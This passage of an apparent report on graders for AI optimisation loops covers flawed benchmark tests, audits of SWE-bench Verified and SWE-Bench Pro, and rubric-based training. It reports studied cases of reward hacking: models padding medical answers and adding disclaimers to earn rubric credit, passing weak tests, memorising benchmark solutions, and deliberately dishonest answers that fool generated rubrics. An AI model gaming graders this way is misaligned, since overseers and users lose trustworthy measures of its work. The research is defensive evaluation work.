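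The tool found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the reference, but a difference doesn't prove an error, because an issue often allows several behaviours. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches and judged only 28.6% to be certainly wrong. A loop that failed every patch that differed from the reference would therefore reject many that may be correct.

Direct measurement suits goals that are already quantities, such as run time, memory use or the length of a delivery route. Its errors often come from noise or from the wording of the target. Run time depends partly on what else the computer is doing, so a loop that keeps the fastest of many candidates selects partly for luck. Anthropic describes a wording error in tasks from METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do. The instructions for several tasks were to reach a stated score, but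 the grader required agents to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions were penalized and did worse than models that ignored them.

### Google's three tiers for AlphaEvolve

For the evaluators that AlphaEvolve's customers write, Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends three tiers.

The first tier, validation, determines whether a program runs at all. It checks syntax, compilation, static analysis and compatibility with the infrastructure, then policy, such as security review and the origin of external components. A program that fails should receive a large negative score, such as −10,000 or −100,000, so that AlphaEvolve ignores it. Google also advises recording the type of failure and the logs, which the search doesn't use but people can examine afterwards.

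The second tier, verification, checks whether the program behaves correctly and respects the constraints of the problem. It runs unit and functional tests and returns the number or percentage passed. Google recommends large penalties here too, to defend against reward hacking.

The third tier measures performance. Depending on the problem, the evaluator may measure the objective directly, calculate it with a formula, test a trained model on data it hasn't seen, or estimate the result by simulation. Google advises returning both the separate measurements and a combined score, and calculating the score in code rather than asking a language model for it.

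The penalties have to be large because the objective may have no natural upper limit. Suppose the score is how many times faster a program makes a calculation, and one candidate scores 500 because it skips half the work. Deducting a point for each failed test would leave it far ahead of a correct program that scores 2. Giving it a score of −10,000 instead puts it below every working program. If the customer adds the penalty to a performance figure that can reach tens of thousands, even −10,000 may be too small.

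### Partial credit

Google recommends giving partial credit to a program that is incomplete but isn't cheating, such as a score of 0.8 for passing 4 of 5 tests. If the evaluator returned no score for the program, AlphaEvolve would ignore it and lose a promising starting point for further changes.

Keeping partial improvements can greatly reduce the number of edits a loop needs. Suppose a program needs five separate repairs, and each edit has a one-in-ten chance of making the next one. A loop that keeps every partial improvement needs about 50 edits on average. If the loop discards everything short of a full pass, a single edit has to make all five repairs, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance if the repairs are independent. Google extends this reasoning to hard constraints. A delivery plan that overloads a truck by 1% is unusable, but if the penalty grows with the overload, the search can score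 that plan as closer to legal than one that overloads the truck by 50%.

The share of tests passed can be a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. For example, a sorting program might have five tests: an empty list, a list with one item, a list of identical items, a list already in order, and a shuffled list. A program that returns its input unchanged passes the first four and scores 0.8 without sorting anything. A real sorting algorithm with a small bug in its final step might score lower. A search that selects programs by score would then build on the one that doesn't sort.

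Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on larger tasks in *LoLBench*. They gave the agents 100 proposals for new features in large software systems, with reference solutions that averaged about 5,500 changed lines. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 52.7% of the FAIL_TO_PASS tests but fully resolved only 14% of the tasks. Peng and colleagues also linked each test to the section of the proposal it checks, and counted a section as complete only if all its tests passed. By that measure, the same agent completed 26.3% of the sections.

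The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. In the Codex harness, GLM-5.2 passed more individual tests than GPT-5.6 Sol (32.0% against 28.6%) but completed far fewer sections (4.8% against 13.6%). Many of its passes were evidently scattered across features that didn't fully work. Giving credit only for complete requirements still provides a score that a loop can improve gradually, and that credit is harder to earn with partly working features.

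Anthropic also recommends partial credit because, in its view, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is meaningfully better than one that fails immediately. That is true for a developer deciding what to fix next, but the customer gets no refund either way. Partial credit is therefore safer for choosing which candidate to develop further than for deciding which one to accept. It is also riskier when the score is used to train a model, as Egashira, Vero and colleagues showed in arithmetic experiments that rewarded near misses.

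### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because many tasks in the original SWE-bench were unfair. One scikit-learn task required a warning whose exact wording appeared nowhere in the issue. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and discarded any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and the 500 in the new benchmark came from the rest.

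Even this strict filter left many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. These were the ones that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found material faults in 59.4% of the problems:

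| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they enforce implementation details that the problem doesn't specify | 35.5% |
| Tests too wide: they check functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows how a narrow test can fail good work. A user reported that pyreverse, the pylint component that draws diagrams of a program's classes, ignored type hints, which declare what kind of value a variable holds. The user wanted the diagram to show that a variable was a string. The developers who fixed this wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name, though the issue doesn't mention it. If an agent solves the problem without creating a function of that name, Python can't load the test file, and the agent fails the task before any test has examined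 its diagram.

Wide tests can arise when a pull request fixes more than the task describes. One SymPy task came from a pull request that fixed three issues with one function, but the problem description covers only the last. Models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that OpenAI selected because a model struggled with them. It represents 82 faulty problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, even if the other 362 problems are all sound. The selection also made the audit more likely to find tests that reject correct work than tests that accept wrong work, because accepting wrong work makes a problem easier and tends to keep it out of the sample.

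OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had been trained on the problems or their solutions. Both the benchmark and the projects behind it are public. The first sign was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the problem statement didn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced the parameter around version 4.1.

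OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. A judge model rated how much the models revealed, and people reviewed the strongest cases. All three had memorized at least some tasks. GPT-5.2-Chat reproduced a gold patch from a fragment of the description, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview recalled details of a repair from the task's identifier alone. OpenAI didn't estimate how many points memorization adds to a score.

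Contamination and narrow tests make each other worse. A model that remembers the name `get_annotation` can pass a test that a better programmer without that memory would fail. If 16% of the problems are close to impossible without such memory, an uncontaminated model would struggle to score much above 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, so further gains could reflect memory as much as skill. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

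### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

That recommendation lasted until July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. In one, investigator agents repeatedly explored each task's code, ran its tests and studied the failures, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and formed an opinion before seeing the automated analysis. They found 249, or 34.1%. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

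Most of the faults fell into four types. Some tests were too strict and enforced details that the prompt didn't specify. Some prompts were underspecified, omitting requirements that the tests enforced and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer. Other tests had low coverage, so an incomplete solution could pass. Other prompts were misleading and pointed towards the wrong behaviour or contradicted the tests.

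The two reviews disagreed most about low coverage. The engineers chose it as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents chose it in only 4.1%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% must include passes on at least a third of the broken ones. Low coverage is part of the explanation, since some of those passes may be due only to weak tests.

These numbers also cover only the tasks that a filter had flagged. The engineers confirmed 87% of those as faulty, but they didn't review the 445 tasks that the filter had cleared. Those may contain further faults, and without a review of them, we can't tell how often the engineers would have called an ordinary task broken. OpenAI was also auditing its own choices, since it had created the first benchmark and recommended the second. Both benchmarks rank OpenAI's models, and faulty tasks that reject correct work make those models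 look worse, so the company has an interest in finding such tasks. But the findings also embarrassed OpenAI, which had to retract advice it had given five months earlier.

### CORE-Bench and the two causes of a higher score

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the benchmark's creators, reports that two changes raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench from 42% to 95%. Replacing their standard agent harness with Claude Code, which is less restrictive, raised the score to 78% under the old grading, about two-thirds of the total gain. Repairs to the grading added the remaining 17 points.

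In CORE-Bench, agents rerun the code of published papers and answer questions about the results, but the benchmark's grader marked some correct answers wrong. The creators had run each task by hand three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range calculated from the spread of the three results. If all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as an error. Other tasks were ambiguous, and the grader rejected reasonable interpretations. After checking the answers by hand, the creators marked eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth because its dataset was no longer online.

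When the benchmark was built, the best agents scored about 20%, and few got far enough to expose these faults. A stronger agent reached correct answers by routes that nobody had anticipated. As candidates improve, false fails can therefore make up a larger share of failures, even if the grader stays the same.

The corrected score is hard to compare with others because the leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives a manually validated figure only for the one agent whose responses the creators regraded. The new harness doesn't help every model. Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower with it.

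### Reference solutions and do-nothing submissions

Testing the grader first on submissions of known quality would have exposed many of these faults. The simplest such submission is a reference solution that should pass every check. Anthropic recommends writing one for each task, because a passing solution proves that the task is solvable and the graders are set up correctly. It also advises that when a frontier model fails a task in all of many trials, a broken task is a more likely cause than an incapable model.

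One reference solution isn't enough to detect narrow tests. The gold patch for the pylint task passes because it contains `get_annotation`. A second correct solution, written by someone who hasn't seen the first, exposes the fault.

The opposite check is to submit a trial that does nothing and confirm that it fails. This requires no calls to a language model. SWE-bench has the check built in, because its FAIL_TO_PASS tests must fail on the unchanged code. It matters most for state checks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports that empty trials passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench. When the right outcome is to change nothing, the designer can also require evidence that the agent did the work, such as telling the customer why a ticket is non-refundable.

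### Property-based tests

An ordinary test compares the output for one input with one expected answer. A property-based test generates many inputs and checks each output against a rule that should hold for every valid input. For a sorting program, the rule could be that the output is in order and contains exactly the same items as the input. A program that returns its input unchanged would fail almost immediately. It is also harder for a candidate to pass such a test by memorizing answers.

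Finding good rules is the hard part. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier study in which language models had moderate success writing valid test code. However, the rules they chose were often trivial, such as that a function returns the right type of value, or weren't true of the function. Trivial rules lead to false passes, and untrue rules lead to false fails.

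Newer tools can find real bugs. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) applied two of them to ten large programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Of these, 44 duplicated other people's earlier reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and fixed 23. Unconfirmed reports aren't necessarily wrong, but a loop that rejected every program that failed such a test would need some way to check whether the failures were real bugs.

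### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects bugs. A tool makes many copies of a correct program, called mutants, each with a small fault, and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. It is more demanding than coverage, the share of lines that the tests execute, because a test can execute a faulty line without checking the result.

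*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether agents can write their own graders. Each agent received a detailed specification of one of 165 applications and had to write a complete test suite for it. The benchmark has an average of 74 mutants per application, and each mutant violates one requirement. The agents also built the applications from the same specifications, and the researchers ran reference tests on these builds.

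| Model | Mutants caught | Valid tests | Reference tests passed by its own program | Cost per suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

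A test is valid if the correct program passes it. The stronger models' tests were nearly all valid, but they missed about half or more of the planted bugs. In one case, the specification required a command to accept several file paths, and the version with the planted bug ignored the second path. Claude Opus 5 tested two paths and caught the bug, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested only one. Access to a working copy of the program didn't improve the scores, so the agents' problem was choosing what to test rather than understanding the specification.

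These mutants are harder to catch than typical bugs, since the researchers refined them so that most would fail exactly one reference test. Even so, the results are a reason for caution in loops where an agent writes both the program and its tests, because a faulty program may pass every test.

Mutation testing can also show which parts of a patch the tests don't check. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) planted faults in agent-written patches for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's tests caught 83.4% of the faults in code that the task needed, but only 31.2% in code that it didn't. Some gap was expected because the study used those same tests to decide which code was needed. But the unneeded code still ends up in the product, largely unchecked by the grader.

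### Wrong patches that added tests catch

The same idea can guide the writing of new tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened SWE-bench Verified in two stages. A language model first wrote tests for the code that the gold patch affects, including lines that no test had reached. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches, and a test to catch each one that still passed.

In one Django task, the fix sends a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password. A new test with a non-text password caught 25 patches that had passed the original test without converting the password to text.

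Across the benchmark, the new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches from the leaderboard's top 30 agents that had passed the original tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. The first batch of generated tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Tests aimed at unreached lines raised this to 198, and tests aimed at patches with planted bugs raised it to 251, so planted bugs were a better guide for writing tests than coverage. The tests in SWE-Bench Pro were no stronger. On 150 of its tasks, the same method lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points.

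How many wrong patches a study finds depends heavily on how it looks for them:

| Check on patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified | Patches checked | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All of the developers' existing tests (Wang and colleagues) | Patches from three agents | 7.8% |
| Differences from the gold patch, with a sample inspected by hand (Wang and colleagues) | Patches from three agents | About 11% (extrapolated) |
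| Generated tests (*UTBoost*) | 584 patches for the 26 tasks found to have weak tests | 15.7% |
| The *UTBoost* tests, as rerun for *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 patches from 30 agents | 1.0% |
| Generated tests aimed at wrong patches (*SWE-ABS*) | 11,041 patches from 30 agents | 19.8% |

The highest figure isn't necessarily the most accurate, because stronger tests can also be unfair. *SWE-ABS* reports that, on manual inspection, the added tests for 53 of the 500 tasks enforced details of the gold patch. The 19.8% figure includes those tasks after repairs. Without them, it is 15.2%. An auditor who applied OpenAI's definition might call even the password test too wide, because the issue, as the paper summarizes it, asks only for a change in how Django passes the password and doesn't mention passwords of other types.

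A loop that strengthens its own tests therefore has to watch for both kinds of error. *SWE-ABS* also generates patches that differ from the gold patch but should behave the same way, and relaxes any test that rejects them. It costs only about $5 for each task it strengthens, but it needs a gold patch to start from, which a loop writing new software doesn't have. *LoLBench* instead lets new tests reach the program only through its public interface, and they can't use a new function's name unless the proposal gives it. The pylint test would have broken that rule. Neither method shows whether a passing patch is good enough to merge, which maintainers judge by wider standards.

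## Rubrics that break quality into criteria

No test suite can check whether an explanation is clear, or whether an answer to a medical question leaves out a serious risk. A loop can grade such work with a rubric, which breaks quality into criteria. A language model usually decides whether the work meets each criterion, and code adds up the results.

Rubrics differ in how finely they divide quality. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. A holistic rubric produces one overall judgement. An analytic rubric gives separate scores for dimensions such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric is a list of statements that are each true or false of the answer. Atomic rubrics suit automated loops because a yes-or-no verdict is easier to check than a mark out of ten.

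### Criteria, weights and the score

An atomic rubric needs a list of criteria, a weight for each, a verdict on each, and a rule for adding them up. A positive weight marks something the answer should do, and a negative weight something it should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write w for a criterion's weight and g for the verdict, which is 1 if the criterion is true of the answer and 0 if it isn't. Their rule is:

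reward = [sum of w·g over positive criteria + sum of |w|·(1 − g) over negative criteria] / sum of |w| over all criteria

The result always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose somebody asks how to store leftover rice, in which bacteria can produce a toxin that survives heating. An invented rubric and its verdicts on one answer might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | True of the answer? | Points earned |
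|---|---|---|---|
| Advises refrigerating cooked rice within an hour | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| States that some bacteria survive cooking as spores | +3 | No | 0 |
| Advises reheating the rice until it steams | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Claims that thorough reheating makes any rice safe | −4 | No | 4 |

The answer earns 11 of 14 points, a reward of 0.79. If it also made the false claim, it would earn 7 points, or 0.50. A blank page would earn 4 points, or 0.29, because it makes no false claims.

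HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, subtracts penalties instead and divides by only the positive points. Under that rule, the same three answers score 0.70, 0.30 and 0. For any one question, the two rules' scores differ only by a fixed shift and scale. GRPO removes both when it compares answers to the same question, so either rule would give the same training signal. The choice matters when a loop averages scores over many questions or applies a fixed pass mark.

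Adding up points also lets strengths offset faults. An answer that meets all three positive criteria but makes the false claim scores 0.71, while one that gives only the fridge advice and says nothing false scores 0.64. If a fault is unacceptable, it is safer to check for it with a gate, which the answer must pass before any other score counts.

### Shared or task-specific, expert or generated

A shared rubric, such as the code-quality rubric in the login example, applies to every candidate. Designers can test its wording once, and its scores are comparable across tasks. But it can't contain the facts a particular answer needs. A rubric written for one task can include the one-hour limit for rice, so the verifier doesn't have to supply it.

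Breaking quality into criteria takes a lot of writing. Mahmoud and colleagues used RubricHub, a dataset with rubrics generated by language models. The rubrics they analyzed had about 26 criteria per question. At that rate, their 12,519 medical training questions would need more than 300,000 criteria, far more than most projects could pay physicians to write.

The physician-written rubrics in HealthBench gave 22.5% of their weight to criteria that check for errors or unwanted content, compared with 8.6% in the model-written rubrics in RubricHub. The two sets cover different questions, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Even the physicians gave most of the weight to content that should be present.

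### Training against a weak and a strong verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues, who mostly study what happens when a model trains on rubric scores, distinguished two possible faults. The verifier may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may omit something that matters.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical questions and, separately, on science questions. In each field, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its verdicts did not affect training.

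Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong verifier agreed on 92% in both fields. The weak verifier wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of all science criteria. Its false-pass rates must be higher, because they divide the same errors by a smaller number of criteria.

To see what the model was learning during training, the researchers compared its answers to 300 test questions in each field every 25 steps. They took the criteria that the training verifier had newly credited since the last comparison and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

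| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

Under the weak verifier, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. The rates started well above the verifier's overall error rate, probably in part because new credits include many borderline criteria, on which a small change of wording can flip the verdict. In larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

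Under the weak verifier, the model's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. Under the strong verifier, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and finished at 0.316. The weak verifier's reward kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't indicate when to stop training.

The panel is a better reference than the weak verifier, but it can also be wrong. When compared with about 3,200 verdicts per field by medical and science experts, its members scored between 79 and 81 on a 100-point measure of agreement called macro-F1. The strong verifier scored 80, and the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Although the weak verifier's agreement with experts was only modestly lower, it gave about seven times as many undeserved credits during training. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because they count only unanimous rejections,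 but this holds only if those rejections are usually right. They also ran each set-up only once.

Calling three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers looked for a cheaper way to tell when to stop training. They had the model write some answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable the same answers were without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. It could therefore serve as a stopping signal, but only for quality as the rubric defines it.

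### Three ways to earn undeserved credit

The researchers collected 53,447 undeserved credits from the four runs and had a language model describe why each occurred. The descriptions fell into three groups of similar size. The examples below use the invented rice rubric again.

| Failure | Share | Loose criterion | Answer that may pass | Tighter wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | "Advises cooling rice quickly and explains why" | Gives the advice without a reason | Two criteria: "Advises refrigerating rice within an hour" and "States that bacteria multiply in warm rice" |
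| Content inferred but not stated | 34.6% | "Makes clear that reheating can't rescue rice left out overnight" | "Throw away rice left out overnight" | "States that reheating doesn't destroy the toxin. Advice to discard the rice is not enough" |
| Loose topical match | 29.4% | "Covers the bacteria involved" | Warns about salmonella | "Names *Bacillus cereus*. A general warning about food poisoning is not enough" |

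Instructions to the verifier do little to prevent the first failure. The grading prompt already told every model to give credit only if all parts of a criterion were met. Splitting the criterion makes that instruction unnecessary, as long as the old weight is divided among the new criteria. The prompt made an exception for lists introduced by "such as" or "including", where one example was enough, so a rubric author who needs every item should give each its own criterion.

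For inferred content, the rubric could require the verifier to quote the sentence that earns the credit. For loose matches, the criterion should state the exact fact and list the near misses that don't count. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test any rewording, so these precautions are reasonable but unproven. The strong verifier made the same three mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but less often.

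### When the verdicts are right and the answers get worse

A better verifier doesn't help if the rubric omits what matters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical model with the one trained under the strong verifier. When the panel judged with the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When the same three models judged without them, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also scored both on a scale from 1 to 7:

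| Dimension | Original model | Trained model | Change on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −0.24 |

Training under the weak verifier lowered overall quality about twice as much as training under the strong one in medicine, and about five times as much in science. Even so, the science model trained under the strong verifier beat the original in only 37.6% of comparisons.

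The judges "without a rubric" still had a detailed prompt that defined the dimensions in the table, which makes it an analytic rubric shared across all questions. The prompt also told them to rank a short, fully accurate answer above one that lists many items and gets several wrong. The experiment therefore shows a conflict between two definitions of quality, one of which favours short answers by design. No people took part in this comparison, so it doesn't establish which model patients or doctors would prefer.

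There is some separate evidence for the loss of accuracy. The researchers extracted the factual claims from the answers and found that the number of incorrect ones grew during training.

### Why rewarding content rewards length

In the generated rubrics, 90.2% of the weight goes to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Adding a sentence can satisfy another of these criteria and rarely undoes one already met. Maximizing the score therefore favors adding anything with even a small chance of meeting a criterion.

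Criteria that penalize errors should have the opposite effect, but they carry little weight and are judged yes or no. An answer fails "contains no medically incorrect statements" with its first error, and further errors don't lower its score on that criterion. The original model already failed nearly two-thirds of the correctness criteria by weight, so many answers had no correctness credit left to lose.

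The medical run under the strong verifier followed this pattern. Its answers met more of the presence criteria (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of the criteria about errors and unwanted content (49.6%, down from 51.6%). The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any answer. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

For a given question, answers that met more presence criteria also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were wrong didn't change with the presence score, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims. These are only correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the model with a different balance of criteria.

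### Adding a precision objective

Ryu, Kim and colleagues ran that kind of experiment in autumn 2026 (*EAT YOUR PRECISION*). A standard rubric reward measures recall, the weighted share of the required content that an answer covers. Their reward, FORK, adds precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct.

A grader model first splits the answer into sentences and matches them to the criteria. Each criterion has one unit of credit, which the matching sentences share. If four sentences repeat the one-hour rule for rice, each gets a quarter. A sentence that helps meet two criteria gets credit from both. The grader then sets a threshold and counts any sentence with less credit as unnecessary. It checks the facts in each sentence separately.

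In its basic form, FORK combines the two measures as their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). An answer with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.3 scores 0.45, where a plain average would give it 0.60. An answer with high coverage therefore still scores low if it is mostly padding.

Ryu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on RubricHub's medical questions with different rewards. GPT-5.4 graded the results. For the win rates, it used the judging prompt from Mahmoud and colleagues.

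| Reward | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Win rate against original (%) | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Rubric coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 9,195 |
| Coverage plus two general criteria, on necessity and accuracy | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 8,457 |
| Coverage with heavier weights on what to avoid | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5 | 9,106 |
| Coverage with new criteria added during training | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6 | 8,736 |
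| Overall preference over the original's answer | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 3,584 |
| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 3,533 |

The obvious fixes to the rubric barely helped. The general criteria require every part of an answer to be needed and every claim to be correct, so removing one of many bad sentences usually doesn't raise the score. FORK scores each sentence, which may explain much of the difference.

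Simply rewarding answers that a judge preferred to the original model's achieved almost as high a win rate, but covered less of the rubric. A version of FORK that gives somewhat more weight to recall raised coverage to 35.8%, level with the standard reward, with a precision of 49.0%. On science questions, the win rate rose from 38.6% with the coverage reward to 61.5% with FORK, but coverage on ResearchQA, a separate science benchmark, fell from 64.4% to 58.9%.

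The win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. One variant of FORK, which measured precision with criteria written for each question in advance, beat the original model in 20.7% of comparisons under the first prompt and 88.6% under another. Basic FORK rose from 68.0% to 84.8%, which put it behind the variant. Ryu and colleagues left the coverage-only models out of this second test, so we don't know how badly those models would do under a prompt that puts less weight on brevity.

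FORK also treats a sentence as necessary only if it contributes to some criterion, so a correct warning that the rubric's author forgot would lower an answer's precision. The training grader's judgements of necessity had a correlation of only 0.53 with the majority verdict of three frontier models.

### Repairing a rubric against adversarial answers

A loop can check for such omissions before training begins. *SWE-ABS* strengthened coding tests with deliberately wrong patches, and *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to rubrics. In one of its examples, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

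In each round, a language model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion while substantially failing the task. The verifier confirms that the answer gets full marks. A separate judge, which sees neither the criteria nor the scores, confirms that the alleged defect is present and serious. Another model then revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the revision preserves the valid criteria. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

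The revised criteria must be atomic, self-contained and non-overlapping. A self-contained criterion includes the facts needed to judge it, and preventing overlap keeps the same content from being rewarded twice. These rules resemble the defences against the verifier failures above.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers in which one answer was known to be better. Rubrics generated directly from the question gave the better answer a higher score in 70.1% of pairs, counting ties as half. RubricArmor reached 77.1%, and the best of the other methods reached 74.0%. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing a bad answer in full, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers that passed the rubric but had no deliberate defects.

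The repaired rubrics weren't much longer. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them. On two of the three benchmark suites, the gains were larger with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier than with any stronger verifier. That fits the idea that self-contained criteria help more when the verifier has less knowledge to draw on.

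The benefits in training were smaller. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well models follow general instructions and corrects for response length, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started with a win rate of 28.9% against a reference model. Training with directly generated rubrics raised this to 30.2%, while training with repaired rubrics raised it to 33.6%. For Qwen3-4B, the corresponding figures were 40.0%, 41.7% and 42.4%. The training verifier and the final judge were both GPT-4.1 models, so they may make some of the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues also warn that each rubric takes several rounds of model calls, and that a mistake by the quality judge can end up in the revised rubric.

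Where people have already scored some answers, a loop can check revisions against those scores instead. *RUBRICWORLD* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for rubrics that language models use to mark students' work. It counts the errors an edit corrects separately from those it introduces. If an edit corrects 6 of 20 wrong decisions and makes 2 of 80 right ones wrong, accuracy rises by four percentage points, but the overall figure doesn't show the two new errors.

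The system accepts an edit only if fresh answers give statistical evidence that it corrects at least 80% of the errors it targets and spoils no more than 8% of the decisions that were right. This takes many marked answers, because even an edit that spoils nothing needs 36 previously correct decisions to meet the 8% limit at 95% confidence for that requirement alone. On a set of student essays, the method raised gpt-5-mini's exact agreement with human scores from 18.2% to 46.7%, so more than half the essays still got a different score from the human one.

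### Stress-testing generated rubrics

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often generated rubrics reward a dishonest answer. Its benchmark has 169 tasks in which the evidence supplied can't support the conclusion the question asks for, so an honest answer has to point this out.

One task required a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence supplied included no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit for 0.0%, reasoning that no trials meant no effect. An attacking model that answered 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, that the evidence supports no estimate, scored 36.

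In the main test, eleven models each wrote rubrics for 150 tasks, with no hint that the tasks were impossible. Claude Opus 5 then wrote an answer designed to score well on each rubric, and a smaller Claude model graded it. A rubric failed if this answer scored at least as high as the honest one and broke the task's certificate, a list of the claims that the evidence allows and forbids. Failure rates ranged from 8% for rubrics by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini. The rates were between 36% and 98% on 45 hard tasks, chosen because at least two of three earlier models had failed them.

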